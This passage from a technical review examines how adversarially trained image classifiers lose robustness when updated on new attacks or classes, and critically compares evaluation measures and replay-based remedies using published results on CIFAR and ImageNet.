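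So at least some of the attacked images were probably computed against a different model or an earlier version of this one. DDeR may still resist such images better than its rivals do, since Wang, Wang and Qian say they compared it with SSEAT under the same settings. But its 68.49% isn't comparable with the leaderboard's 46.69%, and it is weak evidence of how well DDeR would resist someone attacking it directly.

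### Average and union accuracy

Once a model faces several attacks, researchers need some way to combine the results. Suppose there are n images and K attacks, and let c_ik be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack k and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_{ik},\qquad A_{\text{union}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\,c_{ik}$$

The average gives credit for every attack that fails. Union accuracy gives credit for an image only if every attack on it fails.

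Here is an invented example with ten images and three attacks:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Colour shift | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Warping | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 70% |
| Every attack | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 10% |

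The average accuracy is 70%, but someone who can use all three attacks can fool the model on nine out of ten images, so union accuracy is 10%. If all three attacks had instead succeeded only on images 1, 2 and 3, average and union accuracy would both be 70%.

Union accuracy thus depends on how far the model's failures overlap, and nobody can work it out from the separate accuracies a₁ to a_K alone. They only set limits:

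$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{k}(1-a_k)\Big)\;\le\;A_{\text{union}}\;\le\;\min_k a_k$$

In its main CIFAR-10 test, SSEAT scored between 74.10% and 78.35% on five attacks. The error rates add up to about 118%, so its union accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 74.10%. It is probably towards the upper end, because the five attacks are closely related and likely to fool the model on many of the same images.

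An average can also hide a complete failure against one attack. CAD averaged 78.2% over nine attacks of different kinds on CIFAR-10 at the last stage. Scoring 88% on eight of the attacks and zero on the ninth would give the same average.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues report both measures, and the two can differ widely. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on ℓ2 attacks and then fine-tuned it on three others in turn, using only the newest attack each time. The final model's average accuracy over the four attacks was 42.26%, but its union accuracy was 2.49%. It still did well against ℓ2 attacks (66.47%) and colour changes (69.03%), but had almost no protection against warping (3.93%). Someone who saw only its average accuracy and its clean accuracy, which was 90.41%, would not have noticed this weakness.

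Which method ranks higher can depend on the measure. In the same study, the regularized sequential method had a higher average accuracy (58.85%) than a model trained from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image (54.18%). But the model trained from scratch had a higher union accuracy, 37.44% against 34.92%. Union accuracy is the relevant measure for a system that faces a determined attacker.

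A drawback of union accuracy is that adding an attack to the set can lower it but never raise it. When Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested an ℓ2-trained model on twelve kinds of attack, its average accuracy was 44.25% and its union accuracy was 0.10%. Union accuracies are therefore comparable only if they cover the same attacks at the same strengths.

They also require a record of the result for every image under every attack. Wang, Wang and Qian report union accuracy for DDeR and six other methods on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and for all seven it equals the accuracy under ℓ1 to two decimal places. If these were true union accuracies, practically every image that each of the seven models classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack would also have to be classified correctly under the other two. The reported figure is more likely the lowest of the three accuracies, which is the upper limit of union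 accuracy.

### Images that lose protection after an update

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after an update can hide losses as well, because newly protected images offset newly vulnerable ones. Angioni and colleagues count the losses separately. For m test images, the rate of robustness negative flips, the images that lose their protection, is

$$\text{RNF}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{old}}(x'_j)=y_j\;\text{ and }\;\hat y_{\text{new}}(x''_j)\neq y_j\big]$$

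Here x′ is the strongest adversarial input the attack finds against the old model, and x″ is the strongest it finds against the new one. ŷ is a model's prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, replacing a model with a more robust one raised robust accuracy from 58.45% to 59.35%, a net gain of 18 images out of 2,000 tested. But while 144 images gained protection, 126 lost it, a flip rate of 6.30%. Across all the pairs in which the new model was more robust overall, roughly 2% to 6% of images lost protection. A user who depends on one of those images, perhaps a particular road sign or face, is worse off after the upgrade.

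As a remedy, Angioni and colleagues propose robustness-congruent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the new model on adversarial examples and penalizes outputs that move away from the old model's on examples the old model classified correctly. In the comparison above, this lowered the flip rate only from 6.30% to 6.00%, and the average improvement over ten CIFAR-10 updates was 0.18 points. They estimate the standard deviation of a flip rate at about 0.5 points, so the benefit on CIFAR-10 is hard to distinguish from chance. The average improvement on ImageNet was larger, at 0.66 points.

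A sequence of new attacks creates more opportunities for flips than the single fixed attack in these experiments, but flip rate is not a main reported measure for any of the five methods in the protocol table.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Weak tests have misled researchers before. Early defences included programs that cleaned or transformed the input before classification, and groups of models that voted on the answer. Many seemed strong when their inventors ran standard attacks on them. Zhou and Hua note that most of these defences benefited from obfuscated gradients, citing work published in 2018 by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. A defence obfuscates its gradients when it hides or scrambles the information that an attack like PGD uses to choose its next step. The attack then fails, even though damaging alterations still exist within the budget. An attacker who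 understands the defence can find these alterations by estimating the missing gradient or searching without one.

Researchers therefore try to design an attack for each new defence, a practice called adaptive evaluation. AutoAttack detects some weak defences automatically, but it is a fixed set of attacks and can't cover every design.

This matters especially for defences with several parts. An adaptive attacker would try to mislead both the DDeR network that chooses a router and the classifier behind it. Against CAD, the attacker would simultaneously target the original classifier, the defence model and the small network that weights their outputs. CAD's gray-box tests do not include such an attack.

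## How much protection does a model lose when it learns something new?

A classifier retrained on a new attack without any safeguard against forgetting can lose more than half of its accuracy under an old attack in a single update. The loss varies widely with the attacks, their order and the dataset, and some of the largest published losses may come partly from a known fault of one-step training. A classifier that learns new classes without a safeguard loses even more, forgetting nearly everything it learned about the old classes.

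### Retraining on a second attack

Zhou and Hua used ordinary adversarial training on one attack and then another, and compared the result with joint training on both. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on PGD and then FGSM classified 17.14% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 42.56% for joint training. The table gives accuracy under the first attack for both training orders. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

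| Dataset | Under PGD, after PGD then FGSM | Joint training | Under FGSM, after FGSM then PGD | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.56% | 94.29% | 96.48% | 96.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.14% | 42.56% | 34.90% | 49.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.89% | 21.45% | 24.08% | 35.27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.18% | 28.34% | 14.04% | 30.76% |

Zhou and Hua concluded that a network forgets more when an easy attack follows a hard one. They suggest that the network learns the easy attack so quickly that it overfits and gets stuck in a poor solution. Three of the four datasets fit this conclusion, but CIFAR-100 shows the opposite. On that dataset, the network fell 0.6 points short of joint training when FGSM, the easier attack, came last, and 11.2 points short when PGD came last.

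The order should also matter for a simpler reason. PGD searches more thoroughly than FGSM within the same budget, so training on PGD should also protect against FGSM, even if nothing survives from the earlier FGSM training. Training on FGSM gives no such protection against PGD. The order effect therefore reflects both how much protection the last round of training gives and how much the network forgets.

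The figures for FGSM followed by PGD are also odd. On Tiny-ImageNet, the final network scored 14.04% under FGSM but 26.67% under PGD, which should be the harder test. The gap on CIFAR-10 is in the same direction but much smaller. I would put little weight on the exact losses in those columns.

### Changing only the budget

Zhou and Hua also varied the budget of a single attack, training a CIFAR-10 network on PGD at 80/255 and then at 8/255. The network's final accuracy under the larger attack was 10.89%, compared with 36.57% for joint training. When they reversed the order, its final accuracy under the smaller attack was 36.59%, close to the 37.03% from joint training.

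This asymmetry is also unsurprising. Every change that fits a budget of 8/255 also fits a budget of 80/255, so a network that resists the larger attack should also resist the smaller one. Training at 8/255, however, does not require the network to stay resistant to larger changes.

The larger attack was probably much weaker than its budget allowed. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained with ten-step PGD at 16/255 reached 30.65% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Zhou and Hua's network scored 39.35% at five times that budget. Their general settings were ten steps of 2/255, which can move a colour value by at most 20/255 from where the attack starts. If they kept those settings for the larger attack, random noise at the start was the only way it could have used most of its budget.

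### Forgetting or catastrophic overfitting?

FGSM training can destroy protection against PGD even without a sequence of attacks. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% during FGSM training, even on the training images. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues failed in the same way.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked catastrophic overfitting during training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around the thirteenth epoch, accuracy under FGSM jumped and accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed because the network had overfitted to FGSM, the weaker attack. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, FGSM training ended at 0.00% adversarial accuracy unless the researchers stopped it early, while ten-step PGD training reached 50.48%.

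Zhou and Hua's PGD-then-FGSM network looks suspiciously similar. Its FGSM accuracy was more than ten points higher than joint training achieved, while its PGD accuracy fell. Under AutoAttack, which Zhou and Hua report in their supplement, it had almost no protection left:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then FGSM | 60.24% | 17.14% | 0.17% |
| PGD, then clean images | not reported | 15.19% | 0.08% |
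| PGD and FGSM jointly | 49.81% | 42.56% | not reported |
| PGD only | not reported | not reported | 34.71% |

But FGSM can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary training on clean images (second row) did just as much damage without a one-step attack. A network can evidently lose its protection against PGD simply because the new training does nothing to preserve it.

Both causes may contribute to the 17.14% figure, and the published results don't separate them. A better test would keep the FGSM stage from collapsing and then measure how much of the PGD protection remained.

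A defender who mistakes catastrophic overfitting for forgetting might build a replay system when a better FGSM training procedure would have prevented much of the loss. *Fast is better than free* proposes checking PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopping when it collapses. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that adding suitable noise to the attacks can reduce catastrophic overfitting without extra computation, though even a noise-based method still fails at larger perturbation budgets.

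### Losses without one-step training

Networks also forget when every stage uses a multi-step attack. In one of Zhou and Hua's supplementary tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained first on ℓ∞ PGD and then on ℓ2 PGD ended with 21.88% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, compared with 44.84% for joint training. A network trained in the opposite order scored 64.41% under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 78.39% for joint training.

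Dai and colleagues provide the clearest measurements because they report accuracy before and after each update. The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on only the newest attack at each update. The network trained first on ℓ2 attacks, then on StAdv (which warps an image by shifting its pixels), then on ℓ∞ attacks, and finally on Recolor (which changes the colours).

| Latest training attack | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor |
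|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| StAdv | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% |
| Recolor | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% |

The StAdv update lowered the network's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 24 points, and the ℓ∞ update then lowered its accuracy under StAdv by 43 points. But the ℓ∞ update also restored all the lost ℓ2 accuracy, without using a single ℓ2 example. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks both limit how far pixel values can change, so training on one helps against the other. StAdv warps the image instead, and improving robustness to either kind of attack reduced robustness to the other.

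By the end, accuracy under the first three attacks was within about three points of its level before any fine-tuning, so the StAdv and ℓ∞ updates had left almost no lasting benefit. These figures may understate the forgetting, because Dai and colleagues report each model at the point in training where it did best on the attacks known so far.

Evidence from larger image collections is weaker. On ImageNet-1K, Wang and colleagues trained a network without DDeR's components on five attacks in turn. Its final accuracy was 58.13% under the last attack, DeepFool, and between 46.46% and 50.38% under the four earlier ones. They call this severe forgetting, but they don't report accuracy before each update, so the gap could also mean that the DeepFool images were easier to classify. They also tested a sequence of gradually weaker PGD attacks, but every method in that comparison had some protection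 against forgetting.

### Where the loss happens

Zhou and Hua observed that different attacks on one class form separate feature clusters, based on a two-dimensional plot of the network's internal features. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Their method for reducing forgetting brings the clusters together, but it also changes several other parts of training, so we can't tell whether merging the clusters is what reduces forgetting.

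Another experiment by Zhou and Hua gives better evidence about where the loss happens. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD, froze the layers that compute its features, and let only the final layers adapt to the next task. After FGSM training, this network scored 42.51% under PGD, about the same as with joint training. After training on clean images, it scored 45.54% under PGD and 75.02% on clean images. In that sequence, the fully trainable network fell to 15.19% under PGD but scored 83.59% on clean images.

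The damage therefore seems to come mainly from changes to the features. The old features were good enough for a reasonable score on the new task, but ordinary training overwrote them. Freezing them doesn't always work, because features learned from a weak attack don't support a strong defence. When the network was trained against FGSM first, retraining only its final layers on PGD gave just 24.88% accuracy under PGD.

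### Why an update does so much damage

A small random change to a network's parameters usually does little harm. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* tries to explain why training on a new task does so much more. Suppose training on the old task has reached a minimum of its loss, L₁. Let Δθ be the change in the parameters during the new task. The increase in the old loss is then approximately

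$$\Delta L_1\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\xi^{\top}H_1\,\xi\big]$$

H₁ describes the curvature of the old loss in each direction, and ξ is a random change of roughly unit length. The expectation therefore measures how sensitive the old task is to random changes. α measures how strongly the update is aligned with the sensitive directions. It equals 1 for a random update and was about a thousand in the paper's experiments.

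Nearly 10% of the update lay along the most sharply curved 0.06% of directions. This happened even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similar data can't fully account for it. The paper attributes it to training on the old task, which leaves a few directions dominant in the network's weight matrices. Those directions then shape both the old task's sensitivity and the new task's updates. The paper proves a version of this for linear networks, in which the effect appears once the network has more than one layer.

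None of these experiments used adversarial training or a sequence of attacks. The explanation could well apply there too, since the formula works for any loss, including loss under attack. Testing this would require measuring α during an update from one attack to another.

Dai and colleagues look instead at the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Their theorem limits how different the losses under two attacks can be:

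$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

Here L₁ and L₂ are the losses under the two attacks, and C₁ and C₂ are the changes each attack allows. The function h gives the logits, M bounds how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D accounts for the sample having only n images. If neither attack can move the logits far, the network can't be much more vulnerable to one than to the other.

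This suggests that penalising large movements of the logits could reduce forgetting, but it doesn't explain why training on StAdv makes a network more sensitive to ℓ2 attacks. The limit can also be loose, because two attacks may both move the logits a long way and still do equal damage.

### When the new thing is a class

In robust class-incremental learning, new classes arrive in stages while the attack stays the same. Mi, Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, split CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes and trained a ResNet18 on one pair after another. They measured forgetting as

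$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T}a_j^{\,l}-a_j^{\,T}\Big)$$

where T is the number of stages and a_j^l is the accuracy on the classes from stage j after training on stage l. In other words, F is the average fall from each old stage's best accuracy to its final accuracy. They tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Stored images | Final clean accuracy | Forgetting on clean images (points) | Final accuracy under PGD |
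|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 19.66% | 96.39 | 5.17% |
| Adversarial | 0 | 19.34% | 91.93 | 15.65% |
| Ordinary | 200 | 48.80% | 60.00 | 0.27% |
| Adversarial | 200 | 28.18% | 80.58 | 17.86% |
| Ordinary | 5,120 | 83.34% | 15.35 | 0.08% |
| Adversarial | 5,120 | 61.88% | 37.72 | 27.28% |
| Adversarial, all classes jointly | all | 79.33% | n/a | 50.93% |

Without stored images, the network forgot almost everything. Its final accuracy of 19% is about what it would score if it classified nearly all images in the last two classes correctly and all others incorrectly. This is far worse than the forgetting across a sequence of attacks, where Dai and colleagues' network still classified over 90% of clean images correctly after three updates.

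Mi and colleagues found that adversarial training made forgetting worse when models used a replay buffer. Forgetting on clean images rose by 13 to 35 points across four replay methods and two buffer sizes. Without a buffer, forgetting was already almost total, so adversarial training could hardly have made it worse.

Much of the damage comes from confusion between old and new classes, which doesn't arise when the attacks change but the classes stay the same. When the network was given the two classes an image could belong to, forgetting after adversarial training without replay fell from 91.93 to 34.43 points.

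### Why adversarial training speeds up forgetting

Suppose a network that already knows cats is learning horses. An attack on a horse photograph raises the score of some wrong class, which may well be "cat". Training then pushes the "cat" score down. With the usual loss, the strength of this push equals the probability that the network gives to "cat":

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_{\text{cat}}}=f_{\text{cat}}(\tilde x)$$

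Here x̃ is the attacked photograph, h is the logit and f is the probability. If an attack on a horse photograph raises the probability of "cat" from 5% to 40%, training pushes the "cat" logit down eight times as strongly. After training on thousands of attacked horses, the network may hardly ever answer "cat", even for cats. Replaying attacked cat images pushes the logit back up, but a small buffer has too few of them to balance the new data.

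Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, give a similar explanation. They add that this interferes with distillation, because training on attacked images lowers the old classes' scores while distillation is meant to preserve them. Their method, FLAIR, avoids the conflict by training only the new classes' outputs on the new labels and using distillation for the old classes' outputs.

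Cho and colleagues also found that networks lose the flat loss surface around each image that is typical of robust models. On a flat surface, a small change to the image has little effect on the loss. They measured how much the slope and curvature around old images changed from when the network learned them to the end of training. Both changed considerably with every existing method they tested. They suspect this is connected to the loss of robustness, but the measurements don't show which causes which.

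### Small memories and gradient obfuscation

According to Mi and colleagues, a small buffer also makes the network overfit to its few stored images of old classes, which distorts the gradients that the training attack follows. They call this distortion gradient obfuscation. They found that gradient directions in the continually trained network differed greatly from those in a jointly trained one, but less so when the buffer was larger.

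With 200 stored images, accuracy was 17.86% under PGD and 16.94% under AutoAttack. Obfuscated gradients usually make a model look more robust than it is, but if that were happening here, AutoAttack should have lowered accuracy much more than PGD, because one of AutoAttack's components doesn't use gradients. The network seems to be about as weak as the PGD result indicates. The results fit the more modest claim that a small buffer gives the network poor attacks to train on.

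### Logit calibration and robustness-aware replay

Mi and colleagues' first remedy reduces the push against old classes. During training, it subtracts a correction v from each class's logit:

$$h_i^{\text{cal}}=h_i-v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i$$

Here n_i is the number of available training images of class i, and α_i is an adjustable constant (unrelated to the α above). Old classes have few stored images, so they get a larger correction.

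With a buffer of 200 images, the second stage has about 100 images of each old class and 5,000 of each new one. If we ignore α_i, the correction divides the odds of an old class against a new one by 50. For example, "cat" is an old class and "horse" is a new one. If an attacked image of a horse gets equal scores for both, and we ignore the other classes, the correction lowers the probability of "cat" from 50% to about 2%, so training pushes "cat" down 25 times less strongly. For a replayed image of a cat with equal scores, the correction raises the probability of "horse" from 50% to about 98%, so training pushes "horse" down almost twice as hard.

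The network has outputs for all ten classes from the start, so training can suppress a class too strongly before it appears. To prevent this, Mi and colleagues give each future class the average correction of the classes seen so far.

Their other remedy changes which images go into the buffer. Training already runs ten-step PGD, so the program can count the steps at which the altered image fools the network with almost no extra computation. It stores a random selection of the images with a count below five. Images that are easy to attack tend to lie near the boundary between classes, and Mi and colleagues regard them as poor representatives of their class.

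The remedies worked best with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, they raised clean accuracy from 22.42% to 43.34% and cut forgetting on clean images from 77.25 to 33.40 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 15.53% to 18.35%. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 30.49%, with standard adversarial training and 5,120 stored images, about a tenth of the training set. That is far below the 50.93% that joint training achieved under PGD.

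Calibration produced most of the gain in robustness. In Mi and colleagues' TRADES experiment, calibration alone raised accuracy under PGD from 15.72% to 18.58%. Choosing the stored images by robustness added another 1.23 points. Adding the correction for future classes raised clean accuracy by about six points but increased forgetting on clean images from 10.29 to 33.40 points. A network that learns new classes badly has less to forget, so a low forgetting figure isn't necessarily a good result.

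### Boundary augmentation and gradient projection

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead makes use of images near the boundary. Its method, task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), finds images on which the training attack has recently fooled the model. To try to preserve the boundary between old and new classes, it blends an image from an old class with one from a new class in nearly equal parts and mixes their labels to match.

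On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images, TABA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.71% to 19.74% and clean accuracy from 60.36% to 65.97%. Plain Mixup, which blends images without TABA's selection step, did slightly better under AutoAttack (20.36%) but lowered clean accuracy to 46.96%. On CIFAR-100, TABA gained 1.2 points under AutoAttack and lost 1.5 points on clean images.

Bai and colleagues also tried storing boundary images in the buffer, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 10.88%. This supports Mi and colleagues' decision to keep such images out, though TABA's results suggest that they can still be useful for blending. PGD would have overstated these models' robustness, since accuracy with TABA was 38.41% under PGD, almost twice its accuracy under AutoAttack.

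Gradient projection restricts the weight updates. If a layer receives inputs X from an old task and multiplies them by weights W, a weight change ΔW with XΔW = 0 leaves the layer's output on those inputs unchanged. *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds a similar condition to preserve how the output responds to small changes in the image. Before each update, the method removes the part of the gradient that would break either condition. In practice, it protects only the most important directions, because protecting all of them could leave the network unable to learn.

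The experiment used CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. The network knew which task each image belonged to and had a separate first layer and output layer for each task, which makes the test easier than class-incremental learning. Even so, without a remedy, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.3% after the last task, about the same as random guessing. An existing projection method reached 34.4%, and the new method reached 36.6%. The new method's extra condition also made learning harder, and its clean accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 53.7% for the existing method.

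This test used an AutoAttack budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. Ru and colleagues chose smaller budgets because, at the usual ones, robustness dropped sharply after two or three new tasks with every method they tried, including their own.

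## What does replaying past attacks preserve?

Researchers use "replay" for two procedures. A developer can store attacked images and train on them again at later stages, or keep the clean training images and the code for each old attack and rerun the attack on the current model. Stored attack images become less effective against the model as it changes, while a rerun attack always targets its current weaknesses. SSEAT stores images, whereas Dai and colleagues rerun the attacks, and their experiments give much better evidence that replay prevents forgetting.

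### How SSEAT chooses its images

SSEAT trains on clean images first and then on one attack per stage. Wang and colleagues generate 100 attacked images per class for each attack, which makes 1,000 per attack on CIFAR-10. Their buffer also holds 1,000 images, as many as the full training set for one attack. This is large by the standards of continual learning. Mi and colleagues' smaller buffer was only 2% of the size of a new stage.

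After each stage, the program decides which images to keep. It makes several copies of each candidate with random changes, such as shifted colours, a slanted picture or a blanked-out patch, and the model classifies every copy. The image's uncertainty score is

$$r(x)=1-\frac{1}{A}\max_{c}Q_c$$

where A is the number of copies and Q_c is the number that the model assigns to class c. If the model calls eight of ten copies "cat" and two "dog", the score is 0.2. Wang and colleagues take a low score to mean that the image is typical of its class and a high score to mean that it lies near the boundary with another class.

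As written, the formula measures how consistent the model's predictions are, not whether they are correct. An attacked image of a cat that the model classifies as "dog" ten times out of ten scores 0, the same as a cat image that it always classifies correctly.

The program then sorts the candidates from most to least certain and keeps images at even intervals along the list, so the buffer contains a mixture of easy, middling and hard images. Mi and colleagues instead kept only images that were hard to attack. It's unclear whether SSEAT's sorting helps much, because an even sample from a sorted list has roughly the same mixture as a random sample. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with 1,000 images picked at random.

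The candidates at each selection are the images already in the buffer plus the 1,000 from the newest attack. The program has 2,000 candidates for 1,000 places, so it keeps every second image, and each older attack loses about half of its remaining images at every stage. This is roughly what the buffer contains during each stage:

| Now training on | Clean images | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
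|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Attack 2 | 500 | 500 | – | – | – |
| Attack 3 | 250 | 250 | 500 | – | – |
| Attack 4 | 125 | 125 | 250 | 500 | – |
| Attack 5 | 62 | 62 | 125 | 250 | 500 |

By the fifth attack, the first has about six images left per class. After ten attacks it would have one or two in total.

### The consistency loss

SSEAT also uses distillation, which Wang and colleagues call a consistency regularization strategy. For each replayed image, the program makes two randomly altered copies. The previous stage's model classifies one copy and the current model classifies the other. Slightly simplified, the loss is

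$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f_{t-1}(\tilde x_1),\;\hat f_{t}(\tilde x_2)\big)$$

L_adv is the ordinary adversarial training loss, and x̃₁ and x̃₂ are the two copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical class probabilities and grows as they disagree more. λ sets the weight of the JS term.

Before comparing the probabilities, the program divides each model's logits by a temperature τ. Adversarially trained models tend to give unconfident answers, and a τ below 1 makes them more confident. For example, with two classes and logits of 2 and 1, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the first class's probability from 73% to 88%.

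In the full system, the consistency loss applies only to replayed images, so the model can learn the new attack freely. But the loss always matches the new model to the previous one, not to the model that originally learned the old attack. If the previous model has already lost some protection, the loss pushes the new model toward the same weakness.

The paper is unclear about whether the perturbations in replayed images are updated as the model changes. Its formulas call for a new perturbation of every image against the current model, but according to its description of the experiments, each attack algorithm converts the images before training. If the code follows the formulas, it adds a new perturbation to replayed images that already contain one.

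### What the parts of SSEAT add

Wang and colleagues compared SSEAT with a baseline that trains on the same attacks in turn, without replay or the consistency loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the last stage. SIM, DIM and VNIM are attacks related to PGD, designed to fool models other than the one used to compute them.

| Attack | Baseline | SSEAT |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.21% | 74.86% |
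| PGD | 72.49% | 78.35% |
| SIM | 73.12% | 76.79% |
| DIM | 71.18% | 74.10% |
| VNIM | 73.35% | 77.92% |
| Average of these five | 71.67% | 76.40% |
| Average of five attacks not used in training | 71.30% | 75.25% |

A separate experiment tested the consistency loss and replay separately and together. Under RFGSM, a version of FGSM that starts from a random point, the baseline scored 72.84%. The consistency loss alone raised this to 73.20%, replay alone to 75.23%, and both together to 77.66%. Under all five attacks, replay alone beat the consistency loss alone, by 1.7 to 2.4 points, and using both beat replay alone, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. One point is ten test images, so any single difference could be chance. The differences were in the same direction under every attack, although the five results aren't independent because they use the same photographs.

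The evidence that SSEAT preserved anything is weaker. In the last row of the table, the baseline did almost as well on attacks it had never trained on as on those it had, so it had very little attack-specific protection to forget. SSEAT beat the baseline by nearly as much on the unfamiliar attacks (3.9 points) as on the familiar ones (4.7 points), although it had no examples of the unfamiliar attacks to replay.

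When Wang and colleagues trained SSEAT on three attacks per stage instead of one, its accuracy changed by less than one point under each of six attacks. This also suggests that forgetting between stages was not serious, because combining the stages should have helped more if it had been.

A more likely explanation for much of the gain is that the buffer also contains clean images. SSEAT recognises far more clean photographs than the baseline, and a model that recognises the original has a better chance of recognising an altered version. Testing this would require a buffer of only clean images, which the published comparisons don't include.

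On CIFAR-100, SSEAT beat the baseline by 3.5 points under PGD, 5.4 under BIM (a simple multi-step version of FGSM) and 6.3 under SIM. But LBGAT, an adversarial training method that has no replay buffer, came within a point of SSEAT on three of the five attacks.

### Rerunning the old attacks

Dai and colleagues kept the whole training set and compared two ways of rerunning old attacks while fine-tuning a model on a new one. The first, FT MAX, runs every known attack on every image and trains on the version with the highest loss. The second, FT Croce, runs only one attack per batch. It extends a method that Croce and Hein published in 2022 for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. The probability of choosing attack P is

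$$\Pr(P)=\frac{\mathrm{err}(P)}{\sum_{P'\in K(t)}\mathrm{err}(P')}$$

where K(t) is the set of known attacks and err(P) is a running average of the model's loss under P. Suppose these averages matched the error rates of the final FT Croce model, which were 31% for ℓ2, 55% for StAdv, 64% for ℓ∞ and 32% for Recolor. The program would then use ℓ∞ for about 35% of batches, StAdv for 30%, and the other two for about 17% each.

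The table shows CIFAR-10 results after the attack sequence ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, Recolor. The hours are for the last update, or for the full training run if the model was trained from scratch.

| Training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% | 3.11 |
| FT Croce | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
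| FT MAX | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 36.02% | 8.45 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 65.87% | 47.82% | 35.04% | 68.35% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| From scratch, worst attack per image | 57.62% | 52.30% | 41.69% | 65.10% | 37.44% | 61.09 |

Replay raised union accuracy from 2.49% to 29.44% or 36.02%, mostly by preserving protection against StAdv. It barely affected protection against ℓ2, because training on the later ℓ∞ attack restores it. So replay matters most for an old attack that differs from all later attacks. Replaying only such attacks might suit a developer with little computing time, though nobody in this comparison tried it.

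With FT MAX, protection against StAdv stayed nearly constant, at 58.67%, 56.68% and 57.53% after the three updates. With FT Croce, it fell from 54.27% to 48.07% and then to 44.81%. Each new attack takes some of the batches, which leaves fewer for the old ones. Fine-tuning for 25 passes through the data instead of ten reduced the decline, and protection ended at 49.57%.

Replay can't prevent every loss of accuracy, because some losses aren't caused by forgetting. Learning StAdv without replay lowered the model's accuracy under ℓ2 by 24 points. With FT MAX, accuracy fell by just under 13 points, to 57.07%. A model trained from scratch on the worst of the two attacks for each image reached only 58.65%. So about half of the original loss was forgetting that replay prevented, and the rest seems to come from having to resist both attacks with this network and this kind of training.

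Dai and colleagues also tried the order ℓ∞, StAdv, Recolor, ℓ2. Final union accuracy was 41.48% with FT MAX, 37.23% with FT Croce and 15.78% with training on the newest attack only. FT MAX also beat worst-case training from scratch, which stayed at 37.44% because it uses all four attacks at once and so isn't affected by their order. The first attack evidently matters, but they leave open how a defender should choose it.

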